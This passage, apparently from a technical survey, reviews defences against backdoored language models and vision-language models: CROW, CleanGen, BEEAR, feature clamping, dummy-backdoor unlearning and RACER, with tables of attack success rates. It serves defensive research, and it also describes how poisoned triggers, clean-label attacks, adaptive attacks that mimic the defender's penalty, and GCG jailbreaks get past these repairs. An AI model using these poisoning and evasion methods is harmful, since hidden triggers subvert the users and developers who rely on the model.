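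The refusal models were less damaged, so they give a better idea of how much CROW reduces performance. It lowered their average scores by 0.20 on Llama-2-7B, 0.43 on Llama-2-13B and 0.64 on Mistral-7B. A defender might well accept that in return for removing most of a backdoor. But the loss may matter more in practice than these averages suggest. In their later paper, Min and colleagues list "frequent output incoherence" among CROW's limitations.

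The pruning results are evidence that CROW doesn't work simply by damaging the model until the backdoor breaks. Pruning reduced Mistral-7B's average score on the refusal task to 2.76 but left ASR at 58.1%, so general damage isn't enough to remove these backdoors. CROW left ASR at 1.7% while keeping the score at 4.54.

CleanGen runs a second model alongside the suspect one, compares the probabilities that the two models give each token, and replaces suspicious tokens during generation. On Llama-2-7B, it eliminated all the hostile replies and kept helpfulness at about 4.8, a full point above CROW. It did much worse on refusals, leaving an average ASR of 46.5%. CROW also adds no computation once the repair is finished, while CleanGen must run both models for every answer and leaves the backdoor in the weights.

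### The two settings

The defender has to choose ε, the size of the perturbation, and α, the weight of the consistency penalty. Min and colleagues varied each on CodeLlama-7B while holding the other at its usual value.

| α (with ε = 0.1) | ASR | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.35% | 3.93 |
| 3 | 1.61% | 3.89 |
| 5.5 | 0.87% | 3.95 |
| 7 | 0% | 3.50 |
| 11 | 0% | 3.23 |

Changing ε had less effect. At 0.3 and above, ASR was zero, and helpfulness stayed between 3.83 and 3.89. Min and colleagues recommend 0.1, where helpfulness was 3.95. They warn that quality can decline above 0.5, but their results show no such decline up to 1.0.

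They conclude that CROW is relatively insensitive to both settings. But the test was easy, because this backdoor nearly disappears without the penalty, so almost any setting would look adequate. Ordinary fine-tuning had already reduced it to 3.07%, lower than CROW did with α at 0.5, and with a helpfulness score of 4.76.

The harder cases were much more sensitive to α. For the BadNets refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B, CROW left ASR at 19.63%, but Min and colleagues report that raising α by just 1 brought it below 3%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have had no reason to raise α.

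Min and colleagues also chose α according to the planted behaviour. They used 5.5 for hostile replies and code injection and 11 for refusals, which they found harder to remove because the models already had a strong tendency to refuse. The algorithm doesn't use the attacker's target, but these settings depend on it. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to pick one value, which might be too low to remove a refusal backdoor or so high that it makes the model noticeably less helpful for no benefit. Min and colleagues acknowledge that α needs careful tuning and suggest that future versions could adjust it automatically.

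The choice of similarity measure mattered less. Another test converted the hidden states into probability distributions and compared them using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, instead of cosine similarity. With α at 0.5, ASR was 0.67% and helpfulness was 3.73. With α at 5.5, ASR was zero but helpfulness fell to 3.29. This test also used the easy CodeLlama backdoor.

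### Does smoothness limit amplification?

Min and colleagues support CROW with a mathematical argument. A trigger is a small part of the input that causes a large change in the output, so some layers must amplify the difference it makes. They argue that a layer that changes its input only slightly is a near-isometry, meaning that it keeps the distances between points almost the same, and that a chain of such layers couldn't turn a small difference into a large one.

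The weak step is the move from small changes to preserved distances. Consider a layer that works on a single number:

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

A layer can change every input only slightly and still greatly increase the distance between nearby inputs. For example, the function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never changes a number by more than 0.01, but its slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), reaches 11. It maps 0 and 0.001 to 0 and about 0.0094, so the distance between them grows more than ninefold.

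Small changes do impose a weaker limit. If none of N layers moves any point by more than η, two inputs that start a distance d apart can finish at most d + 2Nη apart. With 32 layers and η = 0.01, the layers can add at most 0.64 to the distance. This limits the final distance, but a very small initial difference can still grow by an enormous factor.

Even the weaker limit may constrain a real model very little. A cosine similarity of 0.97 corresponds to a turn of about 14 degrees. Thirty-two such turns could add up to 450 degrees, so the limit would allow the final state to point in any direction. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a layer that doubled every vector would have a consistency loss of zero even though it would double every difference between inputs.

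The adversarial step partly addresses this objection. Without it, CROW would penalise inconsistency between layers only on the clean examples, and the model could behave quite differently on nearby inputs. CROW therefore perturbs each example to a nearby point where the layers are less consistent and applies the penalty there, which extends the consistency to some of the surrounding inputs.

It still doesn't measure amplification, because CROW never compares the hidden states of the clean example with those of the perturbed one. It compares successive layers within the perturbed run. The function f would pass this test at every point, perturbed or not, since it moves none of them by more than 0.01. A penalty on amplification would instead compare the two runs at each layer and ask how far

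‖h⁽ˡ⁾(e + Δ) − h⁽ˡ⁾(e)‖ / ‖Δ‖

rises as l increases.

The perturbation is also only a rough substitute for a trigger. It shifts the embeddings of words already in the prompt, whereas a real trigger such as "BadMagic" adds new tokens and may produce hidden states that such shifts cannot.

The adversarial step does help in practice. Min and colleagues repaired Llama-2-7B with the consistency penalty alone, leaving out the perturbation:

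| Planted behaviour and attack | ASR before | Fine-tuning | Penalty without perturbation | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile replies, BadNets | 65.00% | 21.70% | 1.59% | 0.53% |
| Hostile replies, CTBA | 63.33% | 26.13% | 3.21% | 2.08% |
| Hostile replies, VPI | 13.79% | 0.00% | 0.52% | 0.00% |
| Refusals, BadNets | 94.50% | 98.45% | 48.97% | 19.63% |
| Refusals, CTBA | 82.16% | 46.41% | 18.82% | 2.38% |
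| Refusals, VPI | 98.99% | 76.84% | 13.33% | 0.50% |

The penalty accounted for nearly all of the reduction in ASR on the hostile-reply backdoors, but on the refusal backdoors, adding the perturbation reduced average ASR from 27.0% to 7.5%. Min and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is essential, which is fair for the refusal backdoors. On the three hostile-reply backdoors, it also lowered the models' helpfulness scores from about 4.2 to about 3.8.

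It is harder to explain why the penalty works on unperturbed examples. Clean prompts don't produce the jumps that CROW is supposed to remove, so it isn't obvious why further smoothing on these prompts would affect a backdoor. Perhaps the penalty restricts the layers in a way that carries over to triggered prompts, or perhaps it changes weights that the backdoor happens to use. Measuring layer consistency on triggered prompts before and after repair, and checking whether ASR falls as consistency rises, would help distinguish these explanations.

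Min and colleagues also tried a version that penalised only the difference between the clean and perturbed embeddings. The widest gap had appeared at the start of the network, so a penalty there might have been enough. This version left the BadNets refusal backdoor at 98.00% and the CTBA one at 30.22%. They take this as evidence for penalising every layer. The result is weak evidence about amplification, because this version compares the embeddings before any layer has acted on them.

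The experiments support CROW better than the theory does. They show that penalising differences between layers removes many backdoors that fine-tuning leaves behind, but they do not establish that CROW does this by limiting amplification.

### Topics as triggers, and jailbreaks

Min and colleagues also tested two backdoors triggered by the mention of a topic, Joe Biden, instead of by a fixed phrase. They poisoned 1% of the training data so that the model would give negative answers about him.

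The first backdoor followed the original Virtual Prompt Injection attack. CROW reduced its ASR from 38.09% to 0.58%, and helpfulness rose from 3.52 to 3.97. The second used instructions about the chosen person and was much stronger. CROW reduced its ASR from 89.10% to 3.52%, and helpfulness rose from 4.10 to 4.24. The method therefore isn't limited to triggers that look odd. However, this test didn't compare CROW with fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the consistency penalty.

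All these attacks paired the trigger with altered answers in the training data. CROW did much worse when Zeng and colleagues later tested it on clean-label attacks, where ASR stayed around 90%.

The last experiment tested jailbreaks instead of backdoors. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) finds one by adding a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly changing the tokens to make the model more likely to comply. Like a backdoor trigger, the finished string can look like nonsense and still change the model's behaviour, but nobody trained the model to respond to it.

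Min and colleagues applied CROW to a clean copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat and attacked it with GCG:

| Setting | Jailbreak success rate |
|---|---|
| No CROW | 63.00% |
| α = 1 | 60.00% |
| α = 5.5 | 41.67% |
| α = 11 | 29.00% |

The steady fall in attack success as α rises suggests that the penalty is responsible, and fits the idea that CROW makes a model less sensitive to unusual disturbances in general. But nearly a third of the attacks still worked at the strongest setting, which had lowered CodeLlama-7B's helpfulness by 0.7 points. Training that makes a model less capable can also make it less able to comply with harmful requests, so a fuller test would report helpfulness at each value of α. It would also search for new attack strings against each repaired model, since a string found on the original might fail only because the weights have changed.

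### Attackers who know about CROW

Min and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks. They accept that an attacker who knew about CROW might reduce the jumps between layers or find another route through the network, but expect this to take more effort.

The most direct attempt would add the defender's own penalty to the attacker's training loss:

L_clean + λ · L_backdoor + μ · L_cons(triggered examples),

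where μ sets how strongly training smooths the hidden states on triggered prompts. The resulting backdoor might produce no unusual jumps for CROW to remove. Only someone who trains the model can do this. An attacker who merely slips examples into another developer's dataset has no control over the loss, but could still try out triggers on a similar model and choose the one that disturbs its layers least.

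## Tests of CROW by other groups

Zeng and colleagues, a different group from the one behind BEEAR, found that CROW performed poorly against clean-label attacks. Three other groups tested CROW against attacks that alter the answers, like those Min and colleagues used, and got mixed results.

### Altered and unaltered labels

Zeng and colleagues poisoned three chat models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used news articles sorted by subject, film reviews labelled positive or negative, and the harmful and harmless requests from the research on latent adversarial training. The trigger was a rare word, an ordinary phrase or a sentence style. They planted each backdoor in a dirty-label and a clean-label version, for a total of 54 combinations.

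They compared four defences. Besides CROW and BEEAR, they tested RepGuard, which tries to separate a backdoor's internal features from the model's ordinary ones, and DeCE, which changes the training loss. These are the average attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Defence | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 92.6% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
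| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

The pattern was the same on the other two models. CROW left clean-label ASR at 85.2% on Qwen and 87.6% on Gemma, compared with 10.1% and 13.3% for dirty-label attacks.

Zeng and colleagues' comparison of defences lists identical attack success rates without a defence for all three models, but their later results give different rates for Llama, which the table above uses. The difference is large only for harmful requests. On news and reviews, nearly every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time without a defence. After CROW, dirty-label attacks still succeeded 16.5% of the time on average, and clean-label attacks 93.3%. Zeng and colleagues don't say which value of α they used for CROW, although Min and colleagues had found that a small increase in α could remove a persistent backdoor.

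### Trigger, weights and interaction

To explain the contrast, Zeng and colleagues compared a clean and a poisoned model on clean and triggered inputs, which gives four conditions. They then split the total change in g, the margin of the attacker's label over the true one, into three parts:

total = (g_CT − g_CC) + (g_PC − g_CC) + I.

The first letter stands for the model (clean or poisoned) and the second for the input (clean or triggered). The first bracket is the effect of the trigger alone, and the second is that of the poisoned weights alone. The interaction, I, is whatever effect remains when both are present.

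Take the dirty-label phrase attack on Gemma with news articles, and suppose the clean model's margin on a clean article is −10.0. Adding the trigger moves it to −9.5, an effect of 0.5. Giving the clean article to the poisoned model leaves it at −10.0, an effect of 0.0. Giving the triggered article to the poisoned model moves it to 8.7, a total change of 18.7. The interaction is therefore 18.2:

0.5 + 0.0 + 18.2 = 18.7.

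The interaction made up at least 86.6% of the change in each of the three dirty-label attacks for which the researchers report this split. Any working backdoor would show a large interaction, so they had to look inside the model to distinguish the two kinds of attack.

### Four kinds of feature

Each number in a hidden state usually helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, about 131,000 for Gemma. Each feature has an activation, which measures how strongly it is present, and a direction, which raises some answers' scores and lowers others'. If a feature has an activation of 10 and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the margin, the feature adds 3 to the margin.

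For each backdoor, Zeng and colleagues selected the roughly 60 features whose contributions changed most between the clean model on clean input and the poisoned model on triggered input. They sorted these by average activation in the four conditions. The examples come from Gemma, and the counts cover all three models.

| Role | Clean model: clean, triggered input | Poisoned model: clean, triggered input | Count, dirty-label | Count, clean-label |
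|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction: active only when trigger and poisoned weights combine | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.4, 14.1 | 756 (47.0%) | 338 (20.8%) |
| Suppressed: normally active, but silent when the backdoor fires | 15.6, 14.9 | 13.0, 0.0 | 410 (25.5%) | 340 (20.9%) |
| Mixed: none of the other three patterns | 27.6, 26.1 | 28.7, 52.9 | 311 (19.3%) | 746 (45.9%) |
| Weight-modified: raised by the poisoned weights, with or without the trigger | 2.8, 2.8 | 9.5, 9.8 | 133 (8.3%) | 200 (12.3%) |

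Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label settings, and mixed features were the largest in all 27 clean-label settings. Zeng and colleagues argue that CROW and BEEAR target a separate disturbance that the trigger causes, which suits backdoors built mainly from interaction features. Clean-label backdoors rely more on features that the model also uses for ordinary inputs, so these methods have less to remove. RepGuard changes the model's representations more generally, which Zeng and colleagues think suits entangled features but misses sharp ones.

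### Clamping suspicious features

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether such features cause the backdoor's behaviour by changing them while the model ran. They scored each feature by how far its average activation on the inputs to be protected differed from its average on a small clean set:

s = |μ_suspect − μ_clean| / (σ_clean + ε),

where σ_clean is the standard deviation on the clean set and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature that averages 0.5 on clean inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 14 on suspect inputs scores about 27. The defence replaces the activations of the highest-scoring features with values from a reference model.

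This clamping worked against both dirty-label and clean-label attacks. With the original pretrained model as the reference, Llama's average ASR on each dataset was at most 8.1% for dirty-label attacks and 9.6% for clean-label ones. The highest single ASR on any model was 28.2%. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the highest was 15.4%, and clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of an unpoisoned model's.

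The defender needs a sparse autoencoder for the model, some clean examples and a trustworthy reference model. Anyone who already has a clean model fine-tuned for the same task could use that instead. The suspect inputs must contain enough triggers to move the averages. If only 1% of the inputs contained the trigger, the feature in the example would score 0.27 instead of 27. Zeng and colleagues reported the lowest ASR they could reach with little loss of accuracy, and a defender without the trigger could not tune for that. They present clamping as a test of their explanation rather than a finished defence.

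### Does the explanation hold?

The clamping results are good evidence that the selected features carry the backdoor. They don't test the explanation of why CROW fails, because the researchers chose these features by a different method and clamped them regardless of their role. The researchers also didn't examine which features CROW removes. A direct test would be to repair a clean-label model with CROW and count the features of each kind that still respond to the trigger.

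The feature counts alone predict CROW's success poorly. On Qwen, the dirty-label phrase attack on film reviews had 22 interaction features and 15 mixed ones, and CROW reduced its ASR to 8.2%. The clean-label style attack on harmful requests had 18 interaction features and 25 mixed ones, and its ASR stayed at 90.0%. The datasets and triggers also differ, but the difference in feature counts is modest compared with the difference in ASR.

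The mixed category also consists of features that fit no other category. A feature counts as an interaction feature only if its activation with both the trigger and the poisoned weights is more than twice its highest activation in any other condition, after a small allowance. The mixed feature in the table falls short of this threshold, but it would count as an interaction feature if the required ratio were 1.5, which the researchers also tried.

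The check on this threshold is inconsistent. A stricter ratio can only reduce the number of interaction features, yet their share in Gemma's dirty-label attacks rises from 46.1% to 49.1% when the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2, then falls to 37.1% at 2.5. The main figures, which use a ratio of 2, may therefore come from a different run or a different rule. At every threshold tested, though, dirty-label attacks had more interaction features and clean-label attacks had more mixed ones. The internal difference between the two kinds of attack is probably real, but its role in CROW's failure remains a plausible hypothesis.

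### Dirty-label backdoors that CROW missed

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found that CROW can fail on dirty-label attacks too. They planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B that made it comply with harmful requests. These are the success rates on 99 test requests, with their own method in the last column:

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
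|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, CROW stopped the attack on only eight, two and one of the 99 requests. Zeng and colleagues had measured attack success rates of 12% to 17% after CROW on the same model, also with harmful requests and altered answers. Interaction features dominated those backdoors, so the feature account gives no reason to expect CROW to fail here. Iwahana and colleagues used an α of 10 and trained for five passes, settings close to those Min and colleagues recommend for refusal backdoors. They also counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, and ran each experiment once. Differences in scoring, data or settings could explain the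 disagreement, but neither paper gives enough information to tell which.

*Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that CROW's results varied with the attack, the dataset and the model. Across 20 pairs of attack and classification dataset, CROW left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 35% on Llama-3-8B and 45% on Mistral-7B, with individual results from 0% to 97%. Its worst failure was against the composite attack on text labelled by emotion, where Mistral's ASR was still 96.9% and its accuracy stayed at 90.3%. On Llama, CROW cut ASR to 4.5% for the same attack and dataset, but accuracy fell from 93.8% to 51.1%.

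All three groups compared CROW with a method of their own, so they had little reason to search for CROW's best settings. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily search for them either, so these results may reflect how well CROW works in practice, even if they underestimate what it can do.

### Removing a backdoor by planting another

Iwahana and colleagues' own repair method starts with trigger-activated change, a measure used for channel pruning in image classifiers. They calculated the average change that each trigger made to the hidden state of a prompt's last token, then compared the changes using cosine similarity. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, had similarities of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types still had similarities of 0.6 to 0.8 when both backdoors had the same target behaviour.

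The defender can use this overlap without finding the attacker's trigger. In the main tests, the defender trained the model to comply with 200 harmful requests that contained a known trigger, "BadMagic". The training data also included refusals of untriggered requests, to preserve the model's normal behaviour. The defender then trained the model to refuse requests with that trigger. Unlearning this dummy backdoor also weakened the attacker's. Llama's helpfulness score rose slightly, from 5.30 to 5.44 in the random-string case, whereas BEEAR reduced it to 1.59. On Mistral-7B, the dummy method lowered helpfulness by about half a point.

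Two backdoors with the same purpose might have similar internal effects only because they produce similar answers. To check this, the researchers compared the backdoors with a jailbreak string found by GCG, using 16 requests for which all three produced answers with closely matched meanings. The two backdoors' internal effects were still more similar to each other than to the jailbreak's. This supports a shared mechanism, though the sample is small.

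The method's main limitation is that the defender must know what the attacker's backdoor does. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor for hostile replies, removing it barely affected a backdoor for harmful compliance. CROW doesn't need this information to run, although Min and colleagues adjusted α to the attacker's target. Planting several dummy backdoors might cover more possible behaviours, but it would take more computation and perhaps make the model less helpful.

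### Bias planted by the model's builder

A company that builds a model may want to bias it, and can poison as much of the training data as it likes. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tested CROW and CleanGen in this setting, with poisoned examples making up 5% to 100% of the data. The target behaviour was a positive or negative attitude to abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI.

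GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1. Unpoisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 0.13. The positive backdoors hardly changed this score, so the negative ones are a better test. The composite and EmbedX attacks use trigger words, while the other three are triggered by the topic itself. In the SFT and DPO attacks, the builder plants the bias through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, respectively. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores about 0.25.

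| Attack | Negativity before | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU before | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| VPI | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| SFT | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| DPO | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

CROW removed most of the bias from three attacks but had no useful effect on VPI, the strongest. In another version of VPI, the attacker trained the model to add the biased text after a normal answer. When all the data about Biden was poisoned, CROW raised the negativity score for this version from 0.45 to 0.67. In Min and colleagues' tests, CROW had nearly eliminated the original VPI attack on Biden, but they poisoned only 1% of the data and counted negative answers instead of averaging a score. The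 heavier poisoning may explain part of the difference.

CROW also made the models less capable. Unpoisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 0.46 on MMLU, and after CROW the poisoned versions averaged between 0.29 and 0.40. The attack itself caused much of the drop in the DPO-poisoned model, but CROW lowered the SFT-poisoned model's score from 0.43 to 0.32.

Das and colleagues tested only the composite and SFT attacks on the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, which scores 0.52 on MMLU without a backdoor. CROW brought negativity back close to normal, but average MMLU scores fell from 0.52 for the composite models and 0.49 for the SFT models to between 0.42 and 0.44. With CleanGen, the scores were 0.50 to 0.51.

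CleanGen had a large advantage in these tests because its second model was the unpoisoned version of the same Llama model. A defender who downloads a biased model may have no clean version to compare it with.

### Attacks that survive CROW

Zeng and colleagues' clean-label attack evaded CROW, although they did not design it to do so. It only required choosing which examples received the trigger, which an attacker who can add data to someone else's training set could also do. Neither they nor the other three groups tested a backdoor trained with CROW's own consistency penalty, the most direct adaptive attack. However, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* that a backdoor designed to persist withstood all seven defences they tested, including CROW.

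## RACER: repairing models that read images and text

CROW repairs models that read only text, but many chat models also accept pictures. In these models, a separate network called a vision encoder turns the picture into a series of tokens, which the language model reads along with the tokens of the user's question. An attacker can put a trigger in the picture, the question or both.

*Not All Tokens Are Equal* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACER, a repair method that adapts layer consistency to models that read images and text. One of its authors, Jun Sun, also worked on CROW. RACER needs 100 clean examples and does not use the trigger or the planted behaviour. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that penalises answers that stay too similar when part of a picture changes, but a defender can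 use it only during the original fine-tuning.

### Where the trigger shows

Wei and colleagues compared backdoored models with clean ones. They gave each model 250 inputs with and without the trigger and used CROW's cosine measure to calculate how much the trigger increased the change between successive layers. They report two cases, an image trigger in LLaVA-1.5-7B and a text trigger in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The backdoored and clean models differed mainly in the later layers. The image trigger's effect appeared mostly in the image tokens, and the text trigger's in the text tokens.

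Part of this pattern follows from how the models and the measurement are designed. Each token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so a text trigger cannot affect the image tokens if the image comes first, as it usually does. Wei and colleagues also divided each group's total by the number of tokens in the whole input. There are few text tokens, so their contribution would look small even if an image trigger changed each of them as much as it changed each image token.

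Because image tokens outnumber text tokens, a repair penalty on the average inconsistency over all tokens does little to reduce inconsistency in the text tokens. LLaVA uses 576 tokens for every picture, so with a 40-token question, text makes up about 6.5% of the 616 tokens. If a text trigger raises the average inconsistency of the text tokens by 0.10, the overall average rises by only 0.0065. The same increase in the image tokens would raise it by 0.094.

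### The algorithm

RACER averages the two groups separately. For each pair of neighbouring layers, it computes

I⁽ˡ⁾ = w_v · (1/|V|) Σ_{t∈V} I_t⁽ˡ⁾ + w_t · (1/|T|) Σ_{t∈T} I_t⁽ˡ⁾,

where V is the set of image tokens, T is the set of text tokens, and I_t⁽ˡ⁾ is 1 minus the cosine similarity between token t's hidden states at layers l and l + 1. The image weight w_v is always 1. The text weight w_t is 4 for LLaVA and 3 for the two Qwen models. In the LLaVA example, the text trigger now adds 0.40 to the measure instead of 0.0065, and each text token counts about 58 times as much as an image token.

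The consistency loss, L_cons, is the average of I⁽ˡ⁾ over only the later layers, starting at layer 10 in LLaVA, 16 in Qwen2-VL and 14 in Qwen2.5-VL. Leaving out the early layers also strengthens the penalty on the rest. In a model with 32 pairs of layers, keeping only the last 22 raises each pair's share of the loss from 1/32 to 1/22.

Each training step has two stages. In the first, RACER freezes the weights and searches for a perturbation δ of the image and text embeddings that makes L_cons as large as possible. It starts from zero and takes 20 steps:

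δ ← δ + (ε/20) · sign(∇_δ L_cons).

CROW moves every number by the full ε at once. RACER recalculates the gradient after each small step, so a number can change direction between steps. A number that moves up 14 times and down 6 times ends 0.4ε above where it started.

In the second stage, RACER keeps δ fixed and updates the weights to reduce

L_std + α · L_cons(δ).

As in CROW, the first term is the prediction error on the unperturbed example, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The search adds 20 passes through the model for every batch, so RACER takes much more computation than ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples.

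### A limit on accumulated turning

Wei and colleagues support the method with a bound on how far a token's hidden state can turn between layers a and b:

angle(h_t⁽ᵃ⁾, h_t⁽ᵇ⁾) ≤ Σ_l arccos(1 − I_t⁽ˡ⁾).

The total turn cannot exceed the sum of the individual turns. An inconsistency of 0.005 corresponds to a turn of about 5.7 degrees, so the total is at most about 57 degrees over ten such steps and 126 degrees over 22.

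The bound applies to one token, whereas RACER controls averages. If the average inconsistency at one step is 0.005, up to 10% of the tokens could still reach 0.05, which means turning by about 18 degrees. In a 40-token question, that is four tokens, enough for a short trigger word. Similarly, if a small patch in a picture affects nine of 576 image tokens, an increase of 0.10 in each raises the image average by only 0.0016. Averaging text and image tokens separately prevents the image tokens from diluting a text trigger, but a small trigger can still be diluted by the other tokens in its own group.

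### Results in 36 settings

The tests covered three models, six attacks and two planted behaviours. The image triggers were a small patch of noise, the Blended attack and the SIG wave pattern. The text triggers were the word "BadMagic" and the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." The sixth attack used the patch and "BadMagic" together. Each backdoor made the model either refuse or add a fixed line to an otherwise normal answer.

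RACER reduced the mean ASR from 98.6% to 1.1%. ASR fell to zero in 32 of the 36 settings. Three of the four exceptions were backdoors that made LLaVA add a line, where ASR remained at 20.4% for Blended, 10.4% for "BadMagic" and 7.6% for the combined trigger. The fourth was the patch that made Qwen2.5-VL refuse, which still worked on one of 250 test inputs (0.4%).

Wei and colleagues also tested a version closer to CROW, with one average over all tokens, all layers included and a single perturbation step. These are the ASRs on LLaVA:

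| Trigger | Added line: no repair | Uniform average | RACER | Refusal: no repair | Uniform average | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 90.8% | 1.6% | 0% | 100% | 98.0% | 0% |
| Blended | 99.2% | 90.0% | 20.4% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 0% |
| SIG | 93.6% | 8.0% | 0% | 96.4% | 67.2% | 0% |
| "BadMagic" | 100% | 100% | 10.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Sentence | 99.6% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
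| Patch and "BadMagic" | 99.2% | 98.0% | 7.6% | 99.6% | 100% | 0% |

The uniform average left ASR at 98% to 100% whenever the trigger included text, as expected from the dilution argument. But dilution cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning has no consistency average to dilute and still left ASR at 100% in all six of these settings. The uniform version also failed to remove the refusal backdoors triggered by the patch and Blended, even though image tokens dominate its average.

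### Which changes mattered

To find out which parts of RACER were responsible, Wei and colleagues added them to the uniform version in stages. These are mean ASRs over the three models and six attacks:

| Version | Added line | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | 71.3% | 89.0% |
| With 20 perturbation steps | 69.7% | 87.4% |
| With 20 steps and later layers only | 67.2% | 85.9% |
| With 20 steps and separate averages | 55.1% | 74.3% |
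| With all three, equal weights | 24.8% | 71.2% |
| RACER, with extra weight on text | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The extra steps made little difference on their own. Separate averages and the restriction to later layers worked well together against added lines, but most refusal backdoors remained until the text weight was increased.

The higher text weight also removed backdoors with image triggers. On LLaVA's refusal backdoors, equal weights left a mean ASR of 83.5% over the six attacks, so the three image-only attacks averaged at least 67%, even if the three that included text always succeeded. Raising the text weight to 4 cut ASR to zero for all six. This is surprising if image triggers disturb mainly the image tokens. An image trigger may have to act through the later text tokens to change the answer, in which case a penalty on those tokens would block it.

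Some of RACER's advantage over the uniform version may also come from a stronger overall penalty rather than from better placement. Equal weights add up to 2, while LLaVA's final weights add up to 5. CROW's results on refusal backdoors depended heavily on α, and the RACER paper does not report α or test the earlier versions with a larger one.

Wei and colleagues measured layer consistency on triggered inputs after repair, which the work on CROW did not do. In their two original cases, RACER removed most of the difference between the backdoored and clean models in the later layers, while the uniform version left a large difference. In a third case, the uniform version cut SIG's ASR from 93.6% to 8.0% and also reduced the difference. Consistency and ASR therefore changed together, but any successful repair might make triggered inputs look more normal inside the model. Fine-Pruning would be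 a useful comparison because it completely removed one of LLaVA's patch backdoors without a consistency penalty.

### Cost on clean tasks

RACER slightly lowered the backdoored models' mean accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures, from 70.9% to 70.7% on LLaVA, from 79.5% to 77.7% on Qwen2-VL and from 79.0% to 78.9% on Qwen2.5-VL. As with CROW, comparing repaired models with poisoned ones can hide a loss of performance.

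A defender may also apply RACER to a model that has no backdoor. Wei and colleagues tested this on clean versions of all three models. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely a model's captions match human-written ones, and a higher score is better.

| Clean model | Accuracy: unchanged | Fine-tuned | RACER | Captions: unchanged | Fine-tuned | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.9% | 73.7% | 70.4% | 80.6 | 94.6 | 82.7 |
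| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.4% | 79.9% | 76.9% | 114.0 | 115.3 | 109.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.4% | 80.6% | 75.8% | 85.9 | 91.5 | 90.0 |

RACER lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points on each of the three models. With only 300 questions, a drop of that size on one model could be chance, but similar drops on all three are less likely to be. Accuracy was also 3.0 to 4.8 points lower than after fine-tuning on the same 100 examples. Many defenders would accept this loss to remove a likely backdoor, but it is a noticeable drawback of applying RACER to every model as a precaution.

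### Choosing the settings without the trigger

For each model, Wei and colleagues used one text weight and one starting layer against all 12 backdoors, which is a stricter test than choosing new settings for each attack. But they set these values by hand and compared the alternatives using ASR on the same six attacks, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure ASR.

RACER's results depend on the text weight and the starting layer. On LLaVA, a text weight of 3 left ASR for added lines at 20.1%, compared with 6.4% for a weight of 4. Including every layer left mean ASR at 44.2% on LLaVA, 12.6% on Qwen2-VL and 51.1% on Qwen2.5-VL. The Qwen models did well when starting from layers 14 to 20, but LLaVA did best starting from layer 10 and worse with the later starts.

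Wei and colleagues suggest choosing the layers automatically from the model's behaviour on clean inputs, but have not tested this. Defenders could also plant their own backdoor and tune RACER on it, as Wu and Wang proposed for neuron pruning. Researchers could test whether the settings carry over to an unseen attack by choosing them using five attacks and measuring ASR on the sixth.

### The poisoning rate

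Wei and colleagues poisoned about 300 examples, or 15% of a training set based on 2,000. The share is large, but 300 is a realistic number for an attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

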